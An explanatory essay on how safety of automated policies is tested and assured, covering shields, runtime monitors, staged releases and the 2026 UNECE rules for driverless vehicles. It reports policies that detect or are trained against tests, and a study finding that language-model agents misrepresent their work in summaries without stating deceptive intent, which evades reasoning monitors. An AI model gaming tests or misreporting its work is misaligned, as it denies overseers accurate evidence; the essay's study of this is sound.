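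An unsafe policy can become certain to pass a test if it is trained against that test or can detect it. This comes closer to supporting the strong conclusion, but developers can still use other tests, and a failure is still evidence of a fault.

A missing rule makes passes worthless only as evidence about that rule, as in the box world. The strong conclusion therefore holds for pass/fail tests and unwritten rules, but not for testing in general. The weak conclusion follows from any one of the five premises.

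### Proofs and shields

Formal verification, which Corsi and colleagues applied to their small robot policies, replaces a sample of tests with a proof that covers every input. This meets Dijkstra's objection and prevents a policy from passing by memorising cases. But a proof establishes only the property the engineers wrote down, and if that property involves the surroundings, the proof holds only as far as their model of the surroundings is accurate.

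A shield is a program that checks each action the policy chooses and blocks the unsafe ones. To build one, engineers start with W₀, the set of states that break no rule. They then shrink the set repeatedly:

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ that have at least one action whose every possible outcome is in Wᵢ

They stop when a round removes nothing, and call the remaining set W. While the policy is in W, the shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is also in W.

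Suppose a robot is driving towards a ledge. At each step it can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and then it moves. At a speed of 3 it needs three more cells to stop, because it moves two, then one, then none. If there are five cells left and the policy keeps the speed at 3, the robot will have only two cells left in which to stop. The shield therefore blocks that action and slows the robot to 2 while there are still five cells left.

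If engineers built a shield for the box world without a rule about the box, W₀ would contain every state. The procedure would remove none of them, so the shield would allow the direct route. A general rule against irreversible actions would block that route, but it would also stop a language-model agent from sending any email.

### Monitors, fallbacks and gradual release

A runtime monitor watches a policy in use and triggers a fallback, such as stopping or calling a person, when something looks wrong. It can work without a specific rule if it reacts to anything unfamiliar. Alice's robot had never encountered lava, so a monitor that stopped it on unfamiliar ground would have saved it. The same monitor would not trigger in the box world, because the agent wedges the box on a board it has seen thousands of times.

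A fallback can also fail, as when a remote worker gave a Waymo car wrong information, or cause harm, as Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre did. Engineers have to test fallbacks as thoroughly as the policy itself, and they can overlook a rule in those tests too.

Monitors for language-model agents often read the model's reasoning. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that agents often misrepresent their work without planning any deception in their reasoning. Typically the model writes only that it will now summarise what it has done. A monitor that looks for an intention to deceive will miss the falsehood, but one that compares the summary with the commands the agent ran might catch it.

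Developers can also release a new policy to a small part of a fleet first. This limits how many people a fault can harm while exposing the policy to situations that no tester chose. A staged release works best for common faults. Waymo was driving two million miles a week in autumn 2025, so a two-week trial on 5% of its fleet would cover 200,000 miles. The trial would have a 2% chance of including an event that happens once in 10 million miles. Somebody would also have to notice the event before the trial ended, whereas the false police tip went undiscovered for 72 days.

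### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules have two parallel texts because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 sets conditions for approving vehicles under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

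NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin adopting all or part of a global regulation through its own national process, or to explain in writing why it cannot. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the United States will almost certainly not copy the draft text into its regulations.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that both texts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on a safety case, a safety management system, and in-service monitoring and reporting. The session report appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

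A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence meant to show that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. One claim might be that a car does not move if a person is underneath it. The evidence might be 300 simulated collisions, and the manufacturer would have to argue that the simulator represents a trapped person accurately. A reviewer can challenge any of these, or look for a danger that the manufacturer has not mentioned. But if neither the manufacturer nor the reviewer thinks of a danger, the safety case will not contain a claim about it.

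The safety management system is the company's set of procedures for managing safety from development until after deployment. Manufacturers must have one and submit it to internal and independent external audits. An auditor could ask what the company does when an employee raises the possibility of an unlikely accident, which would have been a useful question at Cruise before the San Francisco crash.

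In-service monitoring is the part most likely to reveal a missing rule. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles on the road, investigate safety-related events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to revise their list of hazards. The vehicles must also store data that investigators can use to reconstruct an event. All of this depends on complete reports, and after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, Cruise left that fact out of its first two reports.

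Tests remain part of the evidence. Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that their simulators are credible. They must also define the conditions in which the vehicle may operate, including roads, speeds and weather, which helps keep use close to what they tested. According to Sidley, authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal that would require manufacturers to find the root cause of any collision during real-world testing. If the driving system had contributed, they would have to show before approval that they had dealt with the cause.

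The draft's requirements for driving are broad. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Another requires the system to aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. A regulator could apply this requirement to a car that drives off with a person underneath, even if nobody had foreseen the situation, though a manufacturer might reply that the collision was already over. An engineer would still have to turn the requirement into specific tests.

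The draft also sets no numerical limits. Connected Automated Driving reports that the standard is to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The authorities therefore have to judge whether a safety case meets it, and two of them could reach different verdicts on the same evidence. The advantage is that manufacturers can't tune their cars to a fixed test.

In May 2026, the experts considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as road users. Its supporters may have found a missing constraint, but some experts asked whether the wording would require cars to respond to insects. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts postponed the question until July.

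In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed several amendments in October, including one saying that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet. Such a plan would matter if the software lacked a safety rule, because every car running that software would lack it too. The next round of drafting starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with the safety case and in-service monitoring on the agenda.
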